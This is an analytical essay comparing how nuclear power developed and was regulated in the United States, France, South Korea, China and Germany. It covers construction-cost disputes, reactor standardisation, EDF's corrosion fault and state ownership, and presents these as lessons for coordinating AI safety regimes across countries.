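# What Divergent National Nuclear Programmes Reveal About Coordinating AI Safety Across Countries

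## How differently did nuclear power turn out in the five countries?

Civil nuclear power is electricity generated by nuclear fission, in plants that each country licenses and inspects under its own laws. The first commercial plants started up in the 1950s. Today about 440 reactors in 31 countries supply about 9% of the world's electricity, according to *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. France, South Korea, China, Germany and the United States started from similar machines. Most of their reactors are pressurised water reactors. American firms developed this type, and the other countries first bought it, or built it under licence, from American or French suppliers. The results differ widely. France now gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and Germany gets none. China has nearly half of the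 world's reactors under construction, while the United States, which has the largest fleet, is building none.

Nuclear power reactors are a better comparison than nuclear weapons for studying national AI safety regimes. A safety regime is the set of laws, regulator, technical requirements and inspection practice by which a country controls a hazardous technology. Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but most look at weapons, including arms-control treaties, inspections for diverted uranium and the balance between rival powers. Weapons treaties aim to stop a technology from spreading or being used, whereas reactor regulators assume that companies will build and sell it, and must decide how safe it has to be, who checks, and how far one country can rely on another's checks. Governments face the same questions about AI. About thirty countries have answered them for reactors,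 most with decades of experience, so we can compare different regimes for the same hazardous technology.

### Reactors, operators and regulators

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split in a controlled chain reaction, and the heat turns water into steam that drives a turbine and generator. A pressurised water reactor keeps the water around the fuel under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and passes the heat to a separate circuit where the steam forms. The main hazard is that the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material can escape. Part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but little radioactive material was released. In March 2011, three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and released a large amount.

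Several organisations share the work of building and running a nuclear plant. A vendor designs the reactor and supplies its main components. An architect-engineer manages the plant's design and construction, and coordinates the contractors. The operator runs the plant, usually owns it, and has primary responsibility for its safety. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea* gives a typical sequence for two reactors under construction at Shin Hanul. The operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), ordered the reactors, steam generators and turbine generators from Doosan Enerbility in March 2023, for 2.9 trillion won ($2.3 billion). Hyundai Engineering & Construction became prime contractor for the main nuclear buildings that December. The regulator issued a construction licence in September 2024, and KHNP's contractors poured the first concrete in May 2025.

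A safety regulator is the public body that decides whether a plant may be built and run. It sets requirements, reviews designs against them, inspects the plant, and can order changes or a shutdown. Approval usually comes in stages. In China, a project needs site approval, then a construction permit, a permit to load fuel and an operating licence, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. An operator may still have to wait for approval after finishing a plant. KHNP completed the reactor now called Saeul 2 in late 2017, but the Korean regulator did not clear it for fuel until February 2019.

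The word "standard" has two meanings in this field. Reactor design standardisation means building the same model repeatedly, as KHNP does with its APR1400. A safety standard is a stated level of protection, or a requirement, that any design must meet. For example, China's 2012 nuclear safety plan requires that no reactor suffer an event of level 3 ("serious incident") or higher on the seven-level international scale. This one standard applies to all the Chinese, French, Russian, Canadian and American designs that run in China. A model sold abroad may have to meet the safety standards of several countries.

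### What each country has now

The five countries diverged in how much they built and in how they control safety. The size of a country's fleet is poor evidence of how it regulates reactors. Germany's lack of reactors, for example, does not show whether its regulators were strict or lax. The table therefore lists owners and regulators beside the reactor counts. The counts and shares are the World Nuclear Association's for October 2026, with one addition for China. Much of the policy column draws on GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an annual overview by Germany's technical safety organisation for nuclear plants.

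| Country | Reactors operating (net capacity) | Being built | Share of electricity, 2025 | Owners | Regulator | Policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 (97 GW) | 0 | 17.7% | Many companies, mostly private | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Longer licences, restarts of closed plants, support for new designs |
| China | 65 (65 GW) | 39 | 5.0% | State groups: CNNC, CGN, SPIC, Huaneng | National Nuclear Safety Administration, under the environment ministry | 110 GW by 2030 |
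| France | 57 (63 GW) | 0 | 68.1% | EDF, owned by the state | Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority | Longer operation; six new EPR2 reactors planned |
| South Korea | 26 (26 GW) | 4 | 31.0% | KHNP, part of the majority state-owned KEPCO group | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | Two further large reactors; 35.6% of electricity by 2038 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0% | Formerly E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall | State ministries, supervised by the federal environment ministry | No nuclear power since April 2023 |

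China's numbers change from month to month. The association listed 38 reactors under construction there in October, and Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* (2026) reports that work on another, Haiyang 5, began on 31 October. Totals also depend on the counting rules. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) cites a Chinese industry count of 59 commercial units at the end of 2025, whereas the World Nuclear Association counts a reactor as soon as it is connected to the grid. Five more Chinese units were connected between February and October 2026. The latest, Tianwan 7, has since completed its test run and entered commercial operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026).

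China generates more nuclear electricity than France but depends on it far less. Chinese reactors produced about 450 terawatt-hours in 2025, which met a twentieth of national demand, while French reactors produced about 376, which met more than two thirds. The countries also differ in how steadily they have built reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) puts China and South Korea among its "pacesetters", countries that have kept building in series. It classes France and the United States as "expanders", which have built recently but have not kept up a programme over the longer term. The association promotes nuclear power, so its labels partly reflect its hopes for what expanders will do next.

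### Five short histories

The American programme began in the late 1950s with the Shippingport station in Pennsylvania. Most of the capacity now running dates from 1967 to 1990, according to US Energy Information Administration data reported by OGN. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities finished many of the plants already under way but started no new ones for about thirty years. Watts Bar 2, a reactor left unfinished in the 1980s, entered service in 2016. Two new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, followed in 2023 and 2024. In August 2025, the Palisades plant in Michigan became the first in the country to return to operating status after being shut down for decommissioning.

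France built reactors faster than any other country had. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, it built 52 between 1975 and 1990, according to CleanTechnica's *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World’s Nuclear Power Capacity* (2025). Orders then dwindled. EDF began building Flamanville 3 in 2007 and expected to finish it in 2012, but it didn't connect to the grid until the end of 2024. It was the first new French reactor since 1999.

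West Germany connected its first power reactor, at Kahl in Bavaria, in 1961 and its last in 1989. After a political phase-out that took more than two decades, Germany's last three plants, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, closed on 15 April 2023.

South Korea passed its Atomic Energy Law in 1958 and began building its first nuclear power plant, Kori 1, in 1972. Westinghouse built it under a turnkey contract, meaning the supplier hands over a finished plant. By the early 1980s eight reactors were under construction. The country first drew on American and French designs and then developed its own standard model. In 2001 the government moved all the nuclear plants from the national utility, KEPCO, into a new subsidiary, KHNP. Construction has continued since, with interruptions as presidents adopted and dropped a policy of phasing out nuclear power.

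China was the last of the five to start, taking its first steps towards nuclear power in 1970. It set up its safety regulator in 1984, before it had a power reactor in service. Growth was slow until about 2005 and rapid afterwards. The State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals of new plants five days after the Fukushima accident began and resumed them in October 2012. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 sets the 110 GW target. On 31 July the State Council approved eight more reactors, six of one Chinese design and two of another (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of eight more reactors*, 2026).

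### What the plants cost to build

Construction cost differs between the countries as much as fleet size does, and researchers disagree about how to measure it. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published cost histories for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors built. Earlier work had covered less than a third, mainly in the United States and France. Their summary is the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, employed two of the three. They used overnight construction cost, which excludes interest during construction, as if the plant were built at once. They found steep increases in the United States, much milder ones in many other countries and a decline in South Korea,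 and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) gives costs in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. American plants cost about $1,000 in the 1960s, and the most expensive of those completed after Three Mile Island cost nearly $11,000. The median reactor that was under construction at the time of the accident and later entered service cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Results still varied widely in this group. The Breakthrough Institute points to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took six years and cost $3,100. In France, costs rose only modestly within a series of similar reactors and went up when EDF moved to a more complex design. South Korea's first reactor cost about $3,500, while two that KHNP's predecessor started in 1997 cost $1,690. The larger reactors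 begun between 2008 and 2013 cost between $1,762 and $2,061, so the Korean decline has partly reversed. Vogtle, which is too recent for the 2016 study, cost about $7,730 on the same basis, roughly four times as much as the recent Korean reactors.

Two groups of energy researchers objected. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, considered the use of overnight cost the worst fault, because reactors take time to build and the people who pay for them also pay interest, which overnight cost excludes. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, made the same complaint and noted that interest averaged 46% of the total upfront cost of an American reactor, based on the original 2016 paper's own figures.

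Overnight cost leaves out interest during construction, and including it would widen the gap between South Korea and the United States if both paid the same rate. If a builder spends money evenly over the construction period and pays 8% a year on it, a five-year project costs about 22% more than its overnight cost, and a fourteen-year project about 80% more. The Korean reactors of the 1990s took between four and five years, while by the late 1970s American plants routinely took twelve to seventeen. The omission is a strong objection to treating overnight cost as the price of a plant, but it does little to weaken the finding that national records diverged.

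The objections to the data are harder to dismiss. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the 2016 paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28, when 24 were operating, and suspected that some of the "costs" were estimates for unfinished plants. If so, the most recent Korean figures are the least reliable. For France, the paper relied on the national audit office, which reported costs only for pairs of reactors and, according to Koomey and colleagues, left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. Restoring that sum raises the French overnight total by 14%, from €73 billion to €83 billion, which is far too little to make the French record look like the American one.

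Koomey and colleagues also objected to including American demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s. These were small and expensive, so they make the long-run American trend look flatter, but they have little bearing on the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant. Without them, the critics argued, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in every country in the dataset except South Korea. Gilbert and colleagues instead compared each plant's budget with its final cost. In their earlier sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%.

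Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied to their critics in *Apples and oranges* (2017). They argued that a budget overrun is different from a trend in actual costs, since a plant can exceed its budget in a country where plants are getting cheaper. They also wrote that financing costs vary so much between economies and periods that including them would hide any change in the cost of construction itself. Lovering had already responded to the charge of selective data in an interview with Reimers, *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (2016). She replied that the paper showed rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan, which someone looking for good news would be unlikely to publish. She added that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times. The critics had also complained that they could not inspect the dataset. The Breakthrough Institute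 now offers it for download, but publishing the data is not the same as auditing the Korean utility's accounts.

The claim that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive therefore relies heavily on evidence from one country, and that evidence is the least checked. Both sides accept the narrower claim that similar reactors had very different cost histories in different countries. Koomey and colleagues wrote that there is at best a separate trend in each country, shaped by its institutions, society, laws and technology. They also cautioned against blaming the American record on a single event, since 40% of US project cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Neither side had data for China, where later work reports falling costs.

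### Four degrees of convergence

Countries' safety regimes can grow more alike even while their reactor fleets and costs differ. This convergence has four degrees, each requiring governments to give up more control than the one before.

The weakest is *shared principles*. Governments agree on general aims, such as giving the operator first responsibility for safety, and each writes its own rules to meet them. With *matching requirements*, national rules are the same in substance, but each regulator still does its own review of each plant. China took a step in this direction when it bought the American AP1000 design. Its regulator worked closely with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and adopted some parallel regulations.

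*Mutual recognition* goes further. One country accepts another's safety approval in place of its own review, so a reactor model approved in one is not examined again on the same matters in the other. In a milder practice, a regulator uses a foreign assessment to save some work but still reaches its own decision. The World Nuclear Association asks for the milder practice in its 2026 outlook, urging regulators to make more use of earlier assessments "while retaining national responsibility for safety decisions". It does not recommend that governments hand over that decision, although it is the trade body that would gain most from quicker approvals.

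The strongest degree is a *single licence*, under which one authority's approval is valid in every participating country. The European Union's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft designs for all member states in this way, but no authority issues a single licence for power reactors.

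## How much did it matter whether a country built one reactor design?

Repeating one reactor design made plants cheaper and quicker to build, but it explains less than half of the difference between French and American construction times. The savings were clearest when the same firm repeated the work. Britain built slowly even though it concentrated on few models at a time, and China has built quickly with several designs at once. Uniformity also creates a safety risk, because reactors of the same design can share a flaw. In 2021 EDF found cracks in the cooling pipes of one reactor and soon had to inspect the same pipes across its fleet.

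### Where the savings come from

The first reactor of a new design carries costs that later copies avoid. Engineers must finish the drawings, suppliers must set up production, and the regulator must review the whole design. When an architect-engineer builds the design again, its staff know the sequence of work, its suppliers make the same parts, and the regulator can reuse much of its first safety review. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) adds that repetition shortens the schedule. A shorter schedule saves money because a site needs thousands of workers and expensive equipment every day, and because each year of delay postpones income and adds interest.

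Researchers usually express the gain as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number of units doubles. At a rate of 10%, the second unit costs 90% as much as the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of the likely cost of fusion plants, gives historical rates for nuclear fission of 2% to 15%, depending on the country and design. Some researchers have found negative rates, meaning that costs rose as more units were built.

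A country can also gain from building few designs at the same time, even before any firm has finished one. Factories can make steam generators or turbines in batches, and the regulator has fewer designs to assess. Economists measure how concentrated construction is with the design concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of each reactor model under construction. If a country is building ten reactors of one model, the index is 1. With five each of two models it is 0.5, and with ten different models it is 0.1. A country building a single reactor also scores 1, so researchers need to account for the number of reactors too.

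### What each country built

EDF was both the operator and the architect-engineer of the French programme, and had completed 58 reactors in six series by 2002. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) lists the overnight cost of every pair of reactors, using the national audit office's figures. The table gives the simple average for each series.

| Series | Reactors | Size | Average cost per kW (2010 euros) | Main change |
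|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 MW | 874 | First series |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 MW | 1,066 | Intermediate cooling system |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 MW | 1,124 | Intermediate cooling system |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 1,276 | Larger reactor |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 1,219 | Layout of the structure around the fuel and circuits |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 MW | 1,443 | Larger; new steam generators, pumps and control room |

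Costs rose mainly when EDF changed series. In each of the last three series, the first pair of reactors cost the most. The first P4 pair, at Paluel, cost €1,531 per kilowatt, while the other P4 pairs cost between €1,129 and €1,287. The first N4 pair cost €1,635 and the second €1,251. The older series don't follow this pattern. Costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the first French reactors to the last, compared with about 7 in the United States. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler had earlier put the French increase at a factor of 3.5, but he had to estimate costs from EDF's annual investment reports.

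EDF's next design, the EPR, went much worse. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) puts the cost of the much-delayed Flamanville 3 at more than €23 billion, against an expected €3.2 billion. According to ITIF, an American think tank, one lesson the French drew was to make reactors easier to build, with fewer and simpler components. Gopych's *The EPR2* (2024) explains that EDF has kept the main steam-producing equipment in its next reactor, the EPR2, as close as possible in size to the EPR's, to reduce manufacturing risks. EDF applied in mid-2023 to build the first two EPR2s at Penly.

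South Korea adopted two standard models in succession, the OPR1000 and the larger APR1400. Korean engineers developed the OPR1000, a 1,000-megawatt reactor, from an American design by Combustion Engineering and built it in series from the 1990s. According to South Korea's unaudited figures, costs rose modestly with the bigger model, as in France.

West Germany standardised late, in the 1980s, when the manufacturer Kraftwerk Union built three nearly identical plants, the Konvoi reactors, at Isar, Emsland and Neckarwestheim. Each took about six years to build, and the state authorities that licensed them could work from largely the same documents. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plants belonged to E.ON, RWE and EnBW when they closed, so separate companies can use the same design. But these were the last reactors the country built, and because all three were under construction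 at the same time, Kraftwerk Union had little chance to apply what it had learned.

The United States had far more variety. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) counts 14 models from four manufacturers among 99 American reactors. That count understates the variety, because utilities customised the size and design of practically every plant and hired many architect-engineers. Costs varied accordingly. Among American reactors completed in 1986, Catawba 2 cost about €2,000 per kilowatt and Hope Creek about €6,250.

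### The effect of repetition on cost

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel made the first statistical comparison of French and American reactor construction costs. They took the American costs from Koomey and Hultman's 2007 dataset. For France, they used the audit office's report and added engineering costs supplied by EDF. The French figures cover pairs of reactors, so they counted each pair as one reactor. This gave them 128 observations from 1966 to 2002.

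Cost and lead time, the years from the start of construction to grid connection, affect each other. A slow project costs more because workers and equipment stand idle, but a utility can also pay more to finish sooner. An ordinary regression would mix the two effects. The researchers therefore estimated two equations together. In simplified form, these are:

ln(cost) = α₀ + α₁ ln(lead time) + α₂ ln(capacity) + α₃ experience + α₄ concentration + controls

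ln(lead time) = β₀ + β₁ ln(capacity) + β₂ experience + β₃ concentration + β₄ ln(expected demand) + controls

"Experience" stands for four variables: the reactors that the same architect-engineer had already completed to the same model and to other models, and those that other firms had completed to the same model and to other models. "Concentration" is the index. The controls include the number of reactors under construction, time trends, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, and, in the cost equation, cement and labour prices.

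Expected demand appears only in the second equation, as the instrument, a variable that changes lead time and should affect cost only through it. A utility that expects electricity demand to grow wants its plant sooner, but future demand should not change the price of concrete today. The researchers measured expected demand by the three-year trend in future electricity consumption, and found that a 1% rise in this measure went with a lead time about 1.2% shorter. The method fails if expected growth also affects costs directly, for example because many utilities order plants at once and bid up the price of components. Controlling for input prices and the number of reactors under construction reduces this problem but may not remove it.

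A 1% longer lead time raised cost by about 1.9%. Of the four kinds of experience, only the architect-engineer's experience with the same reactor model lowered cost significantly. A 1% increase in that experience cut cost by about 0.124%, after allowing for its small effect on lead time. Because the equation is logarithmic, doubling experience multiplies cost by 2 to the power of −0.124, which lowers it by about 8%. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's conclusion that a second unit of the same model by the same firm costs about 12.4% less than the first is therefore somewhat generous.

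To illustrate the possible savings, suppose a country wants eight reactors and the first of any design costs $4 billion. If eight firms each build their own design, the total is $32 billion. If four firms each build two reactors to their own design, each firm's second reactor costs 8% less and the total falls to $30.7 billion. If one firm builds all eight to one design, the eighth costs $3.1 billion and the total is $27.2 billion, 15% less than with eight designs. Real savings would probably be smaller, because only completed reactors count as experience. A firm that took five years per reactor and finished each one before starting the next would need forty years to build eight. Overlapping them would save time but give the firm less experience to draw on.

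Doubling an architect-engineer's experience with other reactor models added about 2% to construction time, and doubling other firms' experience with other models added about 10%. The researchers infer that firms could not directly apply lessons from one type of reactor to another. Because other firms' experience grows year by year, the 10% figure may also reflect tightening safety rules that the time trends did not fully capture.

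Concentrating on fewer reactor models also shortened lead times, which lowered cost indirectly in the main version of the analysis. This saving is less certain than the saving from building the same model again with the same firm. In a version that gave each country its own time trend, concentration still shortened lead times, but it also raised cost directly, by more than the shorter lead times saved. The effect of repeating a model with the same firm barely changed.

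Costs were also about 23% lower where the utility acted as its own architect-engineer, as EDF always did in France. The researchers attribute this to a utility knowing more about what the work should cost when it runs the project itself. Some of the French advantage may have come from EDF's management rather than its choice of reactors.

The French data alone give weaker support for learning. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that each reactor completed in France was associated with costs about 1.2% higher for later reactors. Experience within the same size class offset about 0.5 percentage points of this increase, and experience within the same series offset another 0.6. On these figures, building one more reactor of the same series left costs almost unchanged, while starting a new series brought the increase without the offsets. However, the data covered only 29 pairs of reactors, and size,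 experience and lead time all rose together. An ordinary regression showed no significant effect for any of them. The researchers got their results by first combining the overlapping variables into a smaller number of components.

Standardisation can also conflict with safety improvements. Costs rose with a country's stock of nuclear patents in the Franco-American study, and the researchers attribute this to innovation aimed mainly at safety. In the French data, reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns and less lost output cost more. But later reactors within a series did better on these measures than earlier ones, so repetition may have helped EDF improve operation as well as construction.

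### Concentration in six countries

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tested the effect of concentration more widely by using lead times, which are public even where costs are not. The table shows the average lead times they found for six countries. The last column gives the average number of reactors of the same model that the architect-engineer had already completed.

| Country | Lead time (years) | Concentration index | Previous reactors, same firm and model |
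|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.10 | 0.341 | 3.0 |
| South Korea | 4.90 | 0.672 | 4.0 |
| France | 6.45 | 0.472 | 9.1 |
| Canada | 7.07 | 0.361 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 8.63 | 0.861 | 4.8 |
| United States | 9.27 | 0.152 | 2.1 |

The researchers estimated the index's effect on the logarithm of lead time in two ways, getting a coefficient of −0.291 with a smooth time trend and −0.472 with a separate effect for each year. The French index was 0.320 higher than the American one. Multiplying this difference by each coefficient and converting from logarithms gives a lead time 9% to 14% shorter. From the American average of 9.27 years, that is a reduction of 0.8 to 1.3 years, compared with a gap of 2.8 years between the two countries.

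This estimate is rough, since it assumes that concentration has the same effect in France and the United States. The regression gives each country its own baseline, so its coefficients come from changes within countries over time, not from differences between them. The same analysis suggests that Three Mile Island had a larger effect than concentration on American plants, whose lead times were about 54% longer after the accident, other things being equal. Regulation also forced some of the variety in American designs. According to earlier work by Cooper, which the paper cites, the US regulator's safety guidelines grew from three in 1970 to 143 by 1978, and vendors had to keep changing their designs to comply.

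Britain is the clearest counterexample. It had the highest concentration index of the six countries and the second-longest lead times, although its reactors were the smallest on average. Its builders also had more experience with the same model than those in South Korea or Japan. Japan built fastest, though its index was below France's. Across the six national averages, the index and lead time are almost uncorrelated. Concentration may still help within a country, as the regression suggests, but it did not determine which countries built quickly.

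### China's several designs

China has been trying to reduce the number of designs it builds since 2012. In that year's nuclear safety plan, the environment ministry complained of "multiple types of nuclear reactors, multiple technologies and multiple standards of safety", according to the World Nuclear Association. Central planners also ordered the two largest state nuclear companies to combine their rival designs, CNNC's ACP1000 and CGN's ACPR1000, into one model, Hualong One, according to World Nuclear News' *Hualong One joint venture officially launched*.

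The engineers found it impractical to physically merge the two. CNNC's core had 177 fuel assemblies, each 3.66 metres long, and CGN's had 157 that were 4.3 metres long. CNNC's core prevailed, but the companies still disagreed over the rest of the plant. In August 2016 their joint venture asked a panel of experts to choose between two plans for integrating the designs. Fourteen voted for CNNC's plan, three backed CGN's and three stayed neutral. Nuclear Engineering International reported that officials from four state bodies, including the safety regulator, witnessed the vote.

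Even a state order and an expert vote did not produce a single design. CNNC's version has a larger containment building and makes more use of passive safety systems, which use forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. CGN's version relies on three separate sets of active safety equipment (Davis, 2017, *Interchangeable But Not Identical*; World Nuclear Association). Each company also kept its own suppliers. In August 2017, after the companies had agreed to use common technical standards, a Beijing consultant told Reuters that "there are still in fact two Hualongs" (Nuclear Engineering International, *Chinese companies under pressure to standardise Hualong One*).

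China also builds other models. In late 2025 it had 32 reactors under construction, including 14 Hualongs, ten of the CAP1000 and CAP1400 family derived from the American AP1000, and four Russian VVERs. These figures come from the French fuel company Orano and appear in a presentation by WNTI (2025), a nuclear transport association. If the Hualongs count as one model and the CAP reactors as another, China's concentration index was about 0.31. That is well below the historical averages for France and South Korea, yet Chinese reactors typically take only five or six years to build.

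Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, a comment article in *Nature*, report that China's nuclear construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed broadly stable since. They attribute this mainly to China's effort to make components at home, where some parts, such as charging pumps, cost half as much as imports. They also credit stable regulation, cheap state-backed finance and central coordination of standard designs.

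Shangwei Liu, the lead author, was more sceptical about repetition in a talk published as the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. Plants with a larger share of Chinese contracts cost much less, but costs did not fall significantly with experience in the CNP, one of the two main domestic series. They did in the more standardised CPR series, although domestic supply and larger multi-reactor sites contributed to this. Construction firms put up buildings faster as they gained experience, but installation firms got slower, which Liu attributed to equipment that differed between models and grew more complex. The slowdown in installation gives some support to standardisation, since crews cannot repeat work that changes from one plant to the next.

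The effects of domestic supply and standard designs are hard to separate. A manufacturer has more reason to build a factory for reactor parts if it expects many orders for the same parts. CGN built a nearly complete domestic supply chain around a single model, the CPR-1000, when the industry expected to build 57 of them. Domestic content and experience grew over the same years, so a link between domestic content and cost cannot show how much each contributed. Liu's cost data are also approximate. He collected them from news reports, industry documents and environmental filings, and assumed an interest rate of 3.5% to work out overnight costs.

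The Hualong's record abroad is better evidence that a standard design is not enough to keep costs low. According to Liu, the reactor costs about $2 per watt in China and about twice as much in Pakistan. Chinese companies supplied the design in both countries, so most of the difference must come from local conditions such as labour, supply chains and finance.

China has also paid to replace a standard design. After the Fukushima accident, the government approved no more CPR-1000s. The Hualong, which replaced it, needs about 50% more steel and concrete and costs about 31% more, the World Nuclear Association reports. CNNC said in July 2026 that ten Hualongs were in commercial operation in China and abroad, and that another 37 had approval. CNNC and CGN will each build two demonstration units of an updated version, Hualong One 2.0. CGN has made nearly 100 changes based on experience with the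 first version, and reduced the volume of the main nuclear buildings by 21% at the same power output, according to Nuclear Engineering International. CGN's approach should preserve more of what its builders have learned than EDF's did, because EDF made its reactors larger in two of its later series.

### One fault in many reactors

Similar reactors can share a hidden defect. In late 2021, during the ten-yearly inspection of Civaux 1, EDF found cracks near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to the reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and a corrosive environment together crack a metal. Engineers had not expected it there because they considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant.

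EDF shut all four N4 reactors, including Civaux 1, and found similar defects in the other three. It also found cracks at Penly 1, a P'4 reactor. By May 2022, twelve reactors were out of service for corrosion inspections, according to EDF's *Update nuclear on May 18th 2022* (2022). In August, 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline for routine maintenance or corrosion checks, AFP reported in an article on SpaceWar.

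EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* identifies the four N4 reactors and all twelve P'4 reactors as the most susceptible to corrosion. These 16 made up about 29% of French reactors and 35% of capacity. French nuclear output fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours (23%) in 2022, to 279. Corrosion caused only part of the drop. ASN, the French safety regulator at the time, noted that EDF had already planned a major overhaul of the fleet and had postponed some maintenance during the pandemic.

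Differences between French reactor series limited the damage. ASN reported that the main factors were the geometry of the pipes and the stresses on them from heat and pressure. These varied between series, and the 32 older 900-megawatt reactors were less susceptible. If France had built only one model, the fault could have affected every reactor.

Uniformity also made the fault easier to deal with. After finding cracks at one reactor, EDF knew where to look in others of the same series. It chose to replace the vulnerable pipes at the P'4 reactors as a batch instead of designing a repair for each. Laboratories examined more than 110 weld samples, and their findings on one reactor helped EDF assess the rest.

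Countries can reduce the risk by keeping spare generating capacity or by using more than one design. ASN warned in 2013 that the French electricity system needed enough margin to cope with a fault in several reactors at once. Davis argued that China's two competing Hualong designs could prove useful if something went badly wrong with one of them. Having both would protect only against faults in the systems that differ, since the two versions have the same core.

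## What did state ownership change?

EDF, a state-owned company, could repeat its designs across France because it ran the whole programme. State companies also built the South Korean and Chinese fleets, while most American and German reactors belonged to private or mixed utilities. State ownership made reactors cheaper to finance and helped some troubled projects survive, which may partly explain why China and South Korea are the two countries that have kept building. But state companies have also had some of the industry's worst delays. In South Korea, one state-controlled group bought, designed and checked the parts for its own reactors, and investigators found more than 2,000 forged test documents.

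### Who owned the reactors

France nationalised its electricity companies in 1946 and merged nearly all of them into EDF. The government sold a minority of the shares on the stock market in 2005 and bought them back in 2023, so it never gave up control.

South Korea's government owns slightly more than half of KEPCO, and other investors trade the rest. KEPCO owns KHNP, which runs every reactor in the country, and KEPCO Engineering & Construction (KEPCO E&C), which designs them.

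The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Organisations in China* describes several state nuclear companies in the country. The State Council set up CNNC in 1988, and the company works in everything from uranium mining to waste disposal. CGN developed in Guangdong province, and the provincial government and CNNC each held 45% of it. In 2012 the State Council ordered a change that gave 82% to SASAC, the central body that holds the state's company shares. The government formed SPIC in 2015 by merging a power generator with the company it had created to import foreign reactor technology. Outside investors have minority stakes. CNNC and CGN have both floated the subsidiaries that run their plants, and private capital went into all five projects approved in 2025, according to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*.

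Germany's nuclear plants had both private and government owners. E.ON and RWE were listed companies, but the Swedish state owns Vattenfall, and the state of Baden-Württemberg and its local districts own nearly all of EnBW. In the United States, investor-owned utilities built most of the reactors. The main exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation with seven reactors.

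### What cheap state finance is worth

Construction and financing account for about 80% of the total cost of nuclear power, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables* (2023), so the interest rate matters more than it does for a gas plant, where most of the money goes on fuel. Liu explained in his Belfer Center talk that he assumed a 3.5% rate for China because its state nuclear companies borrow at 3% to 4%. For a private builder, one point of comparison is the 8% that *Potential Early Markets for Fusion Energy* (2021) uses for a high-risk fission project that takes ten years.

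Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $4 billion and the builder borrows and spends the money evenly over T years at an interest rate r. The debt on completion is then:

debt = overnight cost × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r))

The last column of the table shows the yearly payment if the owner repays that debt in equal instalments over 30 years at the same rate.

| Interest rate | Construction time | Debt on completion | Yearly payment |
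|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6 years | $4.44 billion | $242 million |
| 3.5% | 10 years | $4.77 billion | $260 million |
| 8% | 6 years | $5.08 billion | $452 million |
| 8% | 10 years | $6.02 billion | $535 million |

If the plant takes six years to build, the higher interest rate adds 14% to the debt on completion but 87% to the yearly payment, because the owner keeps paying interest for decades. The state-financed plant costs less even if it takes ten years to build and the private one takes six. A four-year delay adds about $0.9 billion to the private owner's debt but only $0.3 billion to the state company's, so low-interest financing also weakens one of the main reasons to finish on time.

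Even at a low interest rate, a project that runs late and over budget accumulates more interest. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) compares two versions of a model American reactor, both financed at 4%. One takes 72 months and the other 98, and their overnight costs are $1.46 billion and $2.53 billion in 1987 dollars. Interest during construction rises from $175 million in the first version to $413 million in the second.

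The table overstates what a country saves through state ownership. Lenders charge state companies less partly because they expect the government to cover any losses, so taxpayers bear a risk that private investors would have charged for. Governments can also provide this backing to companies they don't own. The US Department of Energy guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for the Vogtle project, whose largest owner is the investor-owned utility Georgia Power.

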